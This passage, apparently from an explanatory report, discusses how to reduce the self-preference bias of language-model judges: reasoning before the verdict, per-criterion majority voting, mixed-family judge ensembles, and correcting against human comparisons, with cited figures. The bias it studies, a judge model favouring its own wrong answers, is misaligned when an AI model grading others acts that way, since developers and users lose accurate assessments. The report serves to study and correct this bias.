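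Changing how the judge works may help somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit when they used a stricter control. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict.

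Using several judges can reduce bias if their biases point in different directions, and results from Yang and colleagues suggest they often do. Koyama and colleagues combined several captioning judges and reported less bias with no loss of agreement with people. Combining judges from one model family would be less useful because they may favour the same style.

The most direct check is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. In the test where paraphrasing failed, Li and colleagues also estimated GPT-4's bias on a separate set of pairs and corrected for it, which cut the gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points. A developer could do the same before training, using student and teacher answers that people have compared, and should then repeat the check on the trained student's answers.
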